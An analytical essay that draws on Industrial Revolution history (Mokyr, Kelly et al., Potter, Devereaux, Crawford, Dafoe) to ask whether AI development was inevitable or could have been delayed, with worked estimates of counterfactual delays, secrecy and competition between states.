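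Character.AI, which runs chatbot companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to its collapse. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026), but in December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, and the investors lost nearly everything. The company says the service will keep running, without the accounts of users under 18.

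If the arithmetic of the simplified Jones model applied to AI, halving developers' rewards would double the remaining wait, from 300 years to 600 or from three years to six. The same legal change would therefore cause a much shorter delay late in the process than early on. Investors also weaken the link between rewards and timing, because they fund models years before the profits arrive and may keep doing so after developers lose a few court cases.

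### Who can tell a developer to wait

Investors may also influence what a company does with their money. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, in October 2026, gives them almost no say. A trust elects most of the board, and its members may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. That control lapses if fewer than three of the co-founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) sets out the details.

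In England in 1688, people with money gained control over a ruler who had been spending it. Anthropic's structure does the opposite, protecting the company's leaders from people with money. This appeals on safety grounds because shareholders can't easily punish the company for delaying a model. But the trust's powers can be amended, and by North and Weingast's reasoning, a rule is worth less when the people it binds can revise it. The structure also binds only one company. It may affect how carefully Anthropic builds its models, but it doesn't stop a competitor whose owners want to move quickly.

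Governments can bind every company in their territory, but only there. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. The ban changed the product slightly and had no visible effect on the pace of AI development. Unions face the same limit that Desmet, Greif and Parente found for guilds. The Writers Guild of America won restrictions on Hollywood's use of AI in 2023, but they will protect writers only as long as audiences don't switch to films made elsewhere.

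The United States and China are a harder case, because most of the leading developers are in one or the other. Each government could order its own companies to stop, but not the other's. To that extent, rivalry means that no single government can stop AI development. It also makes each government less willing to stop its own companies. North and Weingast found that rulers broke their promises when they feared for their survival, and a government that has promised to restrain AI will be under similar pressure if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage.

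If each of the two governments had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the other, both would refuse 64 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for ten rulers with the same odds. If rivalry cut each government's chance to 30 per cent, both would refuse only 9 per cent of the time. These figures would not apply if the two governments reached an agreement, because their decisions would no longer be independent, and they have at least begun to talk about AI. Europe's rulers could not realistically have agreed to ban the steam engine. They also had no way to cut off its parts, whereas the United States and a few allies control the best chips and chipmaking machines. An American refusal backed by those controls could slow everyone else for some years. Kay could carry his invention to France in his head, but an AI developer fleeing a hostile government would also need a place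 to house several thousand tons of data-centre equipment.

### Capable models under different rules

If frontier AI depended on one set of institutions, capable models should come only from places that have it. They have in fact come from companies with very different owners, in two very different political systems:

| Developer | Country | Ownership and control | Main early source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
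| Google | United States | Listed; two founders hold a majority of votes | Advertising |
| OpenAI | United States | Non-profit foundation appoints the board | Outside investors |
| Alibaba | China | Listed; senior managers nominate most of the board | Online shopping |
| DeepSeek | China | Private; controlled by its founder | A hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | China | Private; Alibaba among its investors | Outside investors |

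Alibaba is the most informative of these cases. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped its financial affiliate, Ant Group, from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. This is close to the arbitrary government that North and Weingast describe, and by their reasoning it should have discouraged investment. Alibaba still built Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open models. Since 2023, Chinese developers have also had to get official approval before offering chatbots to the public and keep the output within political limits. Their best models are a few months behind the best American ones. Much of western Europe, where property is at least as secure as in the United States, has produced fewer leading models than China.

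The comparison is weaker than it looks, for the reason Crafts gave about the countries that industrialized after Britain. Chinese developers could read American research and buy American-designed chips, so their success doesn't show that China would have produced the first large language models on its own. Both countries also have things in common that the table doesn't show: large companies with money to risk, founders who expect to get rich, and governments that want the technology. Without any of those, frontier AI might well have come much later. But none of them is close to disappearing, and a government that made property less secure to slow AI down would do a great deal of other damage first. It could more sensibly change the rules on copyright, liability and company control, but these mostly affect who builds the models and how carefully.

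## The knowledge test: do ideas and skilled people decide?

John Holker, an English exile, made his career in France by bringing skilled Lancashire workmen to the young cotton industry in Rouen. In 1756 he became inspector-general of foreign manufactures, and part of his job was to recruit more such workmen. He later sent his son to Lancashire for a spinning jenny. France had gifted inventors and better engineering textbooks than Britain, but in Joel Mokyr's view it had too few people who could build what the inventors described.

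### Knowing why a machine works

Mokyr separates knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do things, and thinks lasting growth needs both. Miners had long known that a suction pump can't raise water more than about ten metres. In the 1640s the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli explained that the weight of the surrounding air pushes the water up, and that this weight isn't enough to push it any higher. Once people understood that air presses on everything, they could try to make it do work. Newcomen's engine does this by condensing steam inside a cylinder, so that air pressure drives the piston in.

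Mokyr argues that a craftsman who knows only that a technique works can improve it by trial and error, but that those improvements eventually run out, as they did in every earlier boom. Someone who also knows why it works has a better idea of what to try next. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded Mokyr half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this argument, saying he had "identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Northwestern University's *Joel Mokyr wins Nobel Prize in economics* (2025) lists these prerequisites as useful knowledge, mechanical competence and institutions that favour new technology.

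Mokyr traces the useful knowledge to the Republic of Letters, a community of scholars who wrote to one another across Europe's borders. Its members came to believe that they should share their findings and let others test them, according to *Commanding Nature by Obeying Her* (Spolaore, 2019), a review of Mokyr's book *A Culture of Growth*. They also adopted Francis Bacon's belief that people could use knowledge of nature to improve their lives. Printing and postal services helped these ideas spread, and a scholar who offended one ruler could look for another.

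Mokyr argues that China had no comparable competition between ideas and that its scholars deferred more to ancient authorities. But he doesn't think either outcome was inevitable. He wonders what China would have become if Mohism, a school of thought that valued logic and science, had not vanished while its rival Confucianism flourished.

This makes the takeoff look more contingent than coal or wages do, but how contingent depends on the date. ASA Culture Section's *Symposium* (2020), which calls Mokyr's cultural change "highly contingent", says it had not gone far by 1500 and had matured by about 1700. A few powerful enemies might have stopped it in 1500, but by about 1700 it had followers in so many countries that no single ruler could have.

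The Enlightenment was a European movement, so it can't explain why Britain led. In *A Market for Ideas?*, Vries (2017) points out that it also reached parts of Italy and central Europe that industrialized late, and that economic growth came decades after it. Many of the craftsmen who made the practical inventions had no link to enlightened thinking. Mokyr attributes Britain's lead to its craftsmen, whom other researchers can count.

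### Mechanics in 41 counties

In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) ask why some English counties industrialized between the 1760s and the 1830s while others declined. They find that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explain little of the difference.

No census counted mechanics in the eighteenth century. In the working-paper version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) therefore used the census of 1851, which recorded occupations by age. A man in his sixties in that year had typically started his apprenticeship in the 1790s, under a master who had trained a generation earlier. The share of these men working as mechanics and toolmakers, sorted by county of birth, serves as the measure of early skill. Leaving out a small adjustment for latitude, their main estimate for the 41 counties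 in 1831 is roughly:

share of men in textiles = constant × skill^2.0 × wage^−6.1 × market access^0.8

Skill is the share of mechanics, the wage is what farm labourers earned in the 1760s, and market access reflects how many well-paid customers lived nearby. A county with 10 per cent more mechanics had a textile share about 21 per cent larger, while one with wages 10 per cent higher had a share about 44 per cent smaller. Together these factors account for 70 per cent of the variation between counties. Allen's high-wage thesis would suggest the opposite result for wages within England.

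Gloucestershire is an example of this pattern. It dominated English wool in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had overtaken it. Coal mattered for making metal goods, but Kelly and colleagues think its main contribution to textiles was indirect, because centuries of working metal with coal fires had trained the people who later built the machines.

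With only 41 counties, the findings that some factors didn't matter are weaker than they seem. The estimated exponent for literacy is −1.4, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −5 and 3. The data therefore don't rule out that literacy mattered as much as mechanical skill.

The timing of the skill measure is a more serious problem. Lancashire already had cotton mills in the 1790s, and mills create work for mechanics. Kelly and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, reasoning that fees were low where many skilled masters competed for pupils. The exponent on skill then rises from about 2.1 to 3.2. *The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that the number of masters could itself reflect early industry or trade, which is the problem the fees were meant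 to solve. It also questions the rise, since removing the effect of industry on skill should lower the estimate. The new estimate has a standard error of about 1.2, though, so the rise may be noise.

Comparing English counties can't show why England industrialized before China. All 41 counties had the same Parliament and language, and a book published in London could reach any of them. Comparing them may show the effects of differences between counties, but not how much these shared conditions mattered. Kelly and colleagues accept a version of this point. They note that Asian craftsmen made textiles and ceramics that Europeans envied for centuries, yet Asia did not start an industrial revolution, and they conclude that skilled craftsmen needed the new science as well.

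### 759 careers and 8,000 subscriptions

Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, divide skilled people into major inventors, "tweakers" who improved other people's inventions, and "implementers" who built and maintained the machines. Watt needed all three. He complained in 1765 that smith-work was his main obstacle, and his engine succeeded only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored accurate cylinders for it.

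Meisenzahl and Mokyr used biographical dictionaries and histories of particular industries to compile a sample of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830, mostly tweakers. Two thirds of those whose education they could trace had served an apprenticeship, and a quarter had been to university. More than 40 per cent never took out a patent. Many relied on secrecy or on being first to sell, and some published what they knew. James Small declined to patent his redesigned plough and wrote the standard book on making ploughs.

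The share without patents is striking because holding a patent was one way into the sample, which should have lowered that share. Otherwise, the sample is weak evidence about why Britain led, because it covers only people successful enough to leave a record and there is no comparable list of French mechanics to set against these 759. The many British technicians who found work abroad are better evidence that other countries were short of such people.

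France offers a test of the scholarly half of Mokyr's thesis. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) measured interest in science and the crafts across nearly 200 French cities by counting subscribers per head to the *Encyclopédie*, a compendium of both. They used a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67 per cent on average, compared with 30 per cent for cities without any. The gap was smaller between nearby cities of similar size, but it did not disappear.

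Before 1750 the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Neither literacy nor general book sales predicted growth, so subscriptions probably don't just reflect wealthy people stocking their libraries. A survey of more than 14,000 French firms in the 1840s supports this conclusion. In places with many subscribers, firms in innovative industries were more productive, but firms in older industries were not.

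Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't claim that the *Encyclopédie* caused the growth, and they allow that something deeper, such as geography or local culture, may have produced both the readers and the factories. Their results also suggest that France had plenty of the people Mokyr considers essential, which makes Britain's lead harder to attribute to scholarship and a continental takeoff without Britain easier to imagine.

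### Whether culture came first

The main objection to Mokyr is that the culture of growth may have been largely a result of economic growth rather than its cause. People who see incomes and machines improving have good reason to believe in progress, and growing industries train mechanics.

Books give some evidence of whether belief in progress came before economic growth. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) analysed the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that works using industrial language became more oriented towards progress from the eighteenth century. This shift came before the great textile inventions, or at the latest alongside them. But by Broadberry and Zhai's estimates, British productivity had been rising since the 1640s, so on this measure the optimism came after growth began but before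 the factories.

Skills and industrialization probably influenced each other. The VoxEU column *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes a study that classified over 2.6 million English workers by skill to see how new technology affected the demand for skilled labour. Kelly and colleagues cite a related paper that links the growth of skilled labour to the spread of steam engines, and they describe how the cotton industry made Manchester the world's centre for machine tools by the 1820s.

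The French evidence is the best reply to the objection. If prosperity had created the subscribers, their cities should already have been growing faster between 1700 and 1750, but any difference was too small to measure. So knowledge probably contributed to growth once there was new technology to apply it to. It is much less certain that a change in beliefs started the process.

### Five decisions behind modern AI

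Like Mokyr's history of Europe, histories of modern AI often feature a small group of believers and several lucky breaks. In the early 2000s most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. From 2004 a modest programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a few others to keep working on them. If they had moved to other fields, someone would have had to revive the idea later. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was also working on neural networks, and each year faster computers made them more rewarding to try.

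AI's luckiest break may have been video games. Drawing a game's scenes and training a neural network both require doing the same simple arithmetic many times at once, so gamers had paid for the development of fast, cheap chips that also suited AI. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made these chips much easier to use for other work. If they gave researchers ten times as much useful computation per dollar as ordinary processors, and ordinary processors doubled in value for money every two years, then without games researchers would have waited about 6.6 years for the same performance. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because a large company could have designed a chip for the purpose. Google was using its own by 2015, although by then it already knew that neural networks were worth the expense.

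In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a contest in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in a photograph. Their neural network, trained on two gaming chips, got all five wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used older methods. The result convinced much of the field. But Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group had won several smaller contests with similar networks in 2011, so someone else would very likely have won the larger contest in the same way within a year or two. The collection of labelled photographs used for the contest, which Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009, might have taken longer to replace.

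In 2017, eight researchers working at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It lets a program relate every word in a passage directly to every other. Its central mechanism, called attention, came from a paper that Bengio and two colleagues wrote in Montreal in 2014. A month before the transformer appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that also used attention and could also learn from many words at once. Their design was less general, so without the Google researchers, the transformer itself might have taken another one to three years.

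Google's decision to publish the transformer design mainly affected who benefited from it. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which is based on the transformer. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to find an equivalent or use a weaker one.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. It stood out for betting that much larger models would be much better. A group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and data grow, but OpenAI was more willing to spend money on the idea. Its GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The largest comparable model from any other organization, which Microsoft had announced that February, had 17 billion.

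Other companies' models had been growing more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size in February 2021, nine months after OpenAI. But some of that growth was a response to OpenAI's earlier models. If the other companies had moved at half that pace without OpenAI, one of them would have reached GPT-3's size in February 2022, a delay of 21 months.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 depended least on new knowledge. Google had been testing a conversational model since 2021, Anthropic had trained one by summer 2022 but held it back, and Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public that September. ChatGPT made investors and rival executives hurry, who might otherwise have waited up to another year.

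| Decision | Nearest alternative | Rough delay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Building graphics chips for games | Purpose-built AI chips, which Google had by 2015 | 2–6 years |
| Entering a neural network in the 2012 contest | Cireșan's similar networks in 2011 | 1–2 years |
| Developing the transformer | Facebook's translation system, a month earlier | 1–3 years |
| Betting on scale with GPT-3 | Microsoft's model, a tenth of the size | 9–21 months |
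| Releasing ChatGPT | Character.AI, and unreleased models at Google and Anthropic | Up to 1 year |

These delays are judgments, and the alternatives were not fully independent of the decisions they might have replaced. If all five decisions had gone the other way and the delays added up, language models like today's would have arrived roughly 5 to 14 years later. But researchers waiting for cheaper chips could still have improved their designs and collected data. If the delays had overlapped completely for this reason, the total delay would have equalled the longest one, two to six years.

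One delay can also cause another. Without the 2012 result, fewer students would have entered the field, and fewer people would have been looking for something like the transformer. Some people also contributed to more than one step. Sutskever helped build the 2012 network and later co-founded OpenAI, so a different career for him could have affected three of the five steps.

A long chain of lucky decisions makes the outcome look more fragile than it was. If each of the five decisions had an even chance of going as it did, the chance of all five going that way was about 3 per cent. But that is the chance of this particular history, and advanced AI could also have come from a Swiss network, a Google chip and a Facebook translation system. The decisions probably moved the date by some years. They had more influence on which companies lead, and perhaps on how carefully those companies work.

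No one could have usefully steered any of them. A government in 1999 could have taxed graphics chips, but it would have had no reason to connect them with AI.

### Research when AI does some of it

Mokyr's mechanics mattered because they were scarce and slow to train. The same was true of AI researchers in the 2010s, when companies paid millions for people who knew how to make large networks learn. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. In Meisenzahl and Mokyr's terms, it does the work of many implementers and some tweakers.

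Whether researchers still limit progress depends on the work that remains for them. If a project consists of steps that follow one another, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time it used to take, and k is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. If it does nine tenths of the work at that speed, the project goes 5.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above ten, because people would still do the last tenth at their old pace. People who can do that last part, which might be choosing which questions to pursue and judging whether answers are sound, become more valuable as AI takes over the rest.

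The formula treats the human share as fixed, but developers are trying to shrink it. The formula also leaves out computing power. An AI system doing research can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each may need hundreds of chips for a week. As the human share shrinks, progress will depend more on the number of chips and less on the number of human researchers. Policies aimed at researchers, such as visa rules, will then have less effect than they would have had ten years ago, and export controls on chips will have more.

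Governments have often failed to stop skilled people from leaving. British law banned artisans from emigrating until 1824, but according to Meisenzahl and Mokyr they left in large numbers anyway, even during wars with the countries that hired them. Governments have found it easier to drive skilled people out. After Louis XIV withdrew toleration from French Protestants in 1685, many moved to Britain and added to its stock of skills. Hinton left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked the military funding of American AI research. In both cases, the knowledge moved to another country rather than disappearing.

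### What secrecy can delay

The Republic of Letters depended on open publication, and so did AI research until recently. If Mokyr is right, secrecy should slow progress, because researchers can't build on work they never see.

The size of the effect depends on how long secrets last. Suppose each of five developers makes two useful discoveries a year, and none duplicates another's. If they publish everything, each has ten new discoveries a year to work with. If they keep everything secret for good, each has two. But if every secret leaks after six months, each developer still gets ten a year, with eight of them arriving six months late. Leaks therefore leave rivals with a fixed delay instead of a permanently slower pace. The delay slows progress more when each discovery depends on another developer's previous one, because the six months then recur at every step.

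AI companies' secrets have so far lasted about a year or less. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 and most details of its training when it released the model in March 2023. Google and Anthropic had comparable models about a year later. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published the main points of its training method. Once rivals see that something works, they know where to focus their research, even if nobody explains the method. Staff also change employers, and a rival can train its own model on a public model's answers.

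A few months' delay helps a company more than it helps a government that wants to slow the whole field. Secrecy also harms safety, since it keeps outside researchers from checking the methods.

Stealing a model transfers more than stealing a method, because a model that does research contains much of the skill as well as the ideas. Holker had to persuade Lancashire workmen to move to Rouen one at a time, and each could do only one man's work. Someone who steals a model's files can run as many copies as their chips allow. Guarding those files is therefore more useful than keeping methods secret, and a government can require it.

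## The replacement test: how soon would someone else have done it?

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design. If Bell had lost interest a year earlier, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. The counterfactual delay, meaning how much later an invention would have come without the person who made it, was close to zero. If the same is true of AI, its pioneers may have determined who got the credit and the money without much affecting when the technology was developed.

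### The case that AI was coming anyway

The boldest recent case for this view comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides. They compare civilization to a stream that barriers can slow but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

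Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous discovery as part of their evidence. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

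Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, much as the Spanish did, though the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

Their last argument is that people don't give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute. In their view AI resembles nuclear weapons, since a country without it would soon fall far behind. They expect competition to favour AI that replaces workers completely over tools that assist them, since a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms, while a person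 with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time.

This conclusion suits Mechanize's business, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Its evidence could still be sound. But Mechanize concedes, in its comparison with a stream, that people can delay a technology, and a few years' delay could matter a great deal to a government that needs time to make AI safe.

### Unused wheels and lost concrete

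Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before anyone is born. Drago has a commercial interest on the other side, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, an AI start-up that aims to keep people economically useful.

Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but apparently never on carts, although the Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

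Whether this refutes Barnett and colleagues depends on what "inevitable" means. On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly distinguishes between an invention that someone is bound to build and one that people are bound to adopt widely. The toys show that Mexicans invented the wheel independently, which supports Mechanize, but they also show that a useful invention can go almost unused for centuries. For AI to be transformative, people have to use it on a large scale, so both senses matter.

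Drago also points to lost techniques. In the second century BC the Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made a machine of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the method for making Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases are evidence against the claim that invention follows quickly once the ingredients are in place. They are weaker evidence against the claim about decisive advantages, since no kingdom fell because it lacked a mechanical calendar, and builders could still use stone and brick.

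His most damaging objection is that no case could refute the Mechanize position. Its defenders can always say that an abandoned technology had no decisive advantage, or that an undeveloped one needs more time. Barnett and colleagues could answer this by saying in advance which technologies are decisive and how long each should take. Their claim about GPT-4 has roughly the right form, since it compares when something became possible with when it happened. But it is a single case, and they chose it already knowing the outcome.

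Other inventions seem to have come decades after they were first possible or worth buying. According to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, everything needed for the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put the pieces together. If Allen's figures are right, a spinning jenny would have been worth buying for about sixty years before Hargreaves built one.

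Drago is less convincing when he asks why anyone would need to recruit staff for something inevitable. Even if AI is certain to come, a company can make a lot of money by building it first.

### Counting the runners-up

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, found 261 and concluded that the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues quote him in support. But Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that these lists can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers didn't count the discoveries that only one person made.

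People also record near-misses selectively. Once the telephone had made Bell famous, lawyers and historians had good reason to look for everyone who had almost invented it. Nobody does this for a machine that never existed, so if its only likely inventor gave up and no one else tried, the episode left almost no trace. Yet such a case would show that an inventor was irreplaceable.

A better approach is to start with a list of inventions and look for rivals to each one. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) does this for about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, or 55 per cent, someone else had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72, or 38 per cent, someone else had succeeded or come close. The rate hardly varied between decades, or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.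 The rate is high, but well below the "almost all" that *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by the law professor Mark Lemley, reports from earlier surveys.

Some of Potter's 105 rivals could not have replaced the inventor. Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly couldn't have made one work with the materials of the time. Bell Labs didn't apply for its own patent until 1948. But Potter's count leaves out people who stopped, or never started, because they heard someone else had succeeded, and some of them would have been good replacements. The list contains only inventions that changed history, so it has the same bias against machines that never appeared.

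These counts are all evidence about the last step before an invention. Hall and Héroult both needed a great deal of electricity, which the dynamo had recently made affordable. Their nearly simultaneous discovery shows that someone would soon have found a way to make cheap aluminium once the world had dynamos, but not that the world was bound to have dynamos.

### Ideas that nobody else was working on

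Clancy looked for relevant studies and found that multiple discovery is rare in ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this would eventually happen to about 2.5 per cent of projects. Structural biologists usually submit new protein models to a shared database before publishing, so the database shows when teams unknowingly worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate is much lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who invented something first, equivalent to about 0.02 per cent of the patents it granted.

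These rates give a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. If someone else has a chance p of making the discovery in any given year, then:

chance that nobody has made it after t years = (1 − p)^t

| Yearly chance of a replacement | Nobody after 5 years | Nobody after 20 years | Replacement as likely as not after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (ordinary research) | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% (Clancy's example of an important discovery) | 59% | 12% | 7 years |
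| 50% (an invented figure for a crowded race) | 3% | Almost 0% | 1 year |

The discoverer of something important is easier to replace because more people are looking for it. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted nearly fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that losing any one discoverer would change many of the details of science and technology but not their main lines.

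The formula assumes that the chance is the same every year, but it may rise as people learn more about related subjects, or fall if they move on to other things.

Wars provide a small-scale version of the comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards. After 1914, scientists cited papers from the enemy side 85 per cent less, and the two sides' research subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years when he found that Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on similar problems. Isolated communities therefore don't always discover the same things in the same order. But Clancy sees no clear sign that the separation greatly harmed mathematics as a whole, perhaps because both sides had found the most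 important results.

The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people pursue them at first. In the early 2000s, only a handful of researchers kept work on neural networks going. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, several large companies were working on much the same thing. The yearly chance of a replacement may have risen from roughly the first row of the table to roughly the last. If so, AI may once have depended on a few stubborn individuals, even if nobody could now stop it by dropping out.

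Potter is less worried about such ideas. His list includes inventions whose value people recognized only later, and he still found rivals for most of the inventions on it. He admits this is weak evidence, because he didn't count the late-recognized inventions separately.

### Farming many times, industry once

Devereaux notes in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* that people began farming independently in many places, while industry began in one place and spread from there. Industry may have spread too fast for a second origin to appear, so this difference doesn't show that farming was bound to happen and industry was a fluke. In 1790 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, was already spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island, and by about 1800 William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium. The first farmers in Mexico, by contrast, knew nothing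 of farming in the Near East and had thousands of years to work it out for themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a single origin proves. Suppose that four regions besides Britain could each have started an industrial revolution independently, at an average rate of once in a thousand years. If British methods took 50 years to reach them, the chance that any of them would have started first is only 18 per cent. If they had been isolated for 3,000 years, at least one would almost certainly have started. A historian might begin by thinking it equally likely that these regions were on their way to industrializing and that they never would have done so on their own. After seeing none of them start in those 50 years, the historian should raise the probability of the second view only from 50 to 55 per cent.

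Farming's many origins all came after the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and steadier. That change may have helped to set off all of them, in which case they are not fully independent evidence that people everywhere tend to invent farming.

### Was Rome short of luck or short of time?

Devereaux, a historian of the ancient world, thinks the path to industry was very narrow because each early machine needed buyers while it still worked poorly. Coal mines bought Newcomen's engine, and Britain dug deep for coal because it had cleared most of its woods. Forest covered only about 15 per cent of England in 1000 and later fell to around 5 per cent. Europeans had learned to make the strong metal cylinders that engines need by competing for three centuries to build better cannon. British textile makers, who imported Indian cotton, then had a use for large amounts of turning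 power.

The Romans burned mostly wood, spun thread on hand-held spindles and had no cannon. Even with plans for Newcomen's steam engine, they would have had to either develop new ways of working metal or cast every part in bronze, and they would still have had no profitable use for the engine. Devereaux can't rule out another route to industry, but he doesn't know of a plausible one. He wonders whether steam engines would have stayed at the mines if Spain or Portugal, rather than Britain, had controlled India.

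Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of progress, answers him in a Roots of Progress essay with the same title, *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?* Crawford agrees that Rome was nowhere near an industrial revolution but gives broader reasons. The Romans had no cast iron for machines, no printing, no experimental method and very clumsy arithmetic. They had barely begun to use wind and water power, so they had little reason to turn to coal. Crawford thinks they might have industrialized within centuries if the empire had survived. He also finds it implausible that a Britain without coal would still be pre-industrial a thousand years later.

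Rome lacked both Devereaux's narrow conditions and Crawford's broad ones, so it can't settle this disagreement. British cotton is a better test, and it supports Crawford's view. Arkwright's early mills ran on water power, so the textile industry didn't have to wait for a good steam engine. Coal may still have been necessary to sustain growth, as Wrigley argues, but the first steps were less tightly linked than Devereaux suggests.

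Crawford's positive evidence is weaker. He points to the long rise in world output as a sign of an underlying process, but we have only one such history, and the graph would look the same if the rise had depended on luck. He also assumes that a society would have enough time to industrialize. Devereaux notes that Rome's prosperity came largely from peace, a common currency and safe shipping, and disappeared when the empire fell. Song China also had a long period of rising productivity that didn't last.

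The two views are more compatible than they appear. Suppose that an economy needs five centuries of unbroken progress to industrialize and has an even chance of collapse in each century. A single attempt then has about a 3 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 80 per cent. On those odds, industrialization would probably happen somewhere eventually, even though any particular country would be lucky to achieve it.

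### Competition between states and companies

Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on the idea that people can't refuse a technology that gives others a decisive advantage. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism that could produce this result. Groups adopt different technologies and ways of organizing themselves. Those that become richer or stronger in war as a result conquer the others or take their markets, or the others copy them to survive. Effective technologies therefore spread even if most people would rather do without them. Dafoe thinks people have a lot of freedom to shape technology locally and in the short term, but much less globally and in the long term, particularly where competition is fierce.

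This helps to explain the unused wheel. No neighbour of the Aztecs moved armies or goods on wheels, so the Aztecs were at no competitive disadvantage without them until the Spanish arrived. Japan likewise restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries. American warships forced it to reconsider in 1853, and by 1872 it had its first railway.

Competition of this kind can spread a technology only after somebody has developed it, so we can't use Dafoe's account to predict how soon a first version will appear. Competition also favours technologies that help their users beat rivals, even though everyone may be worse off once all the rivals have them.

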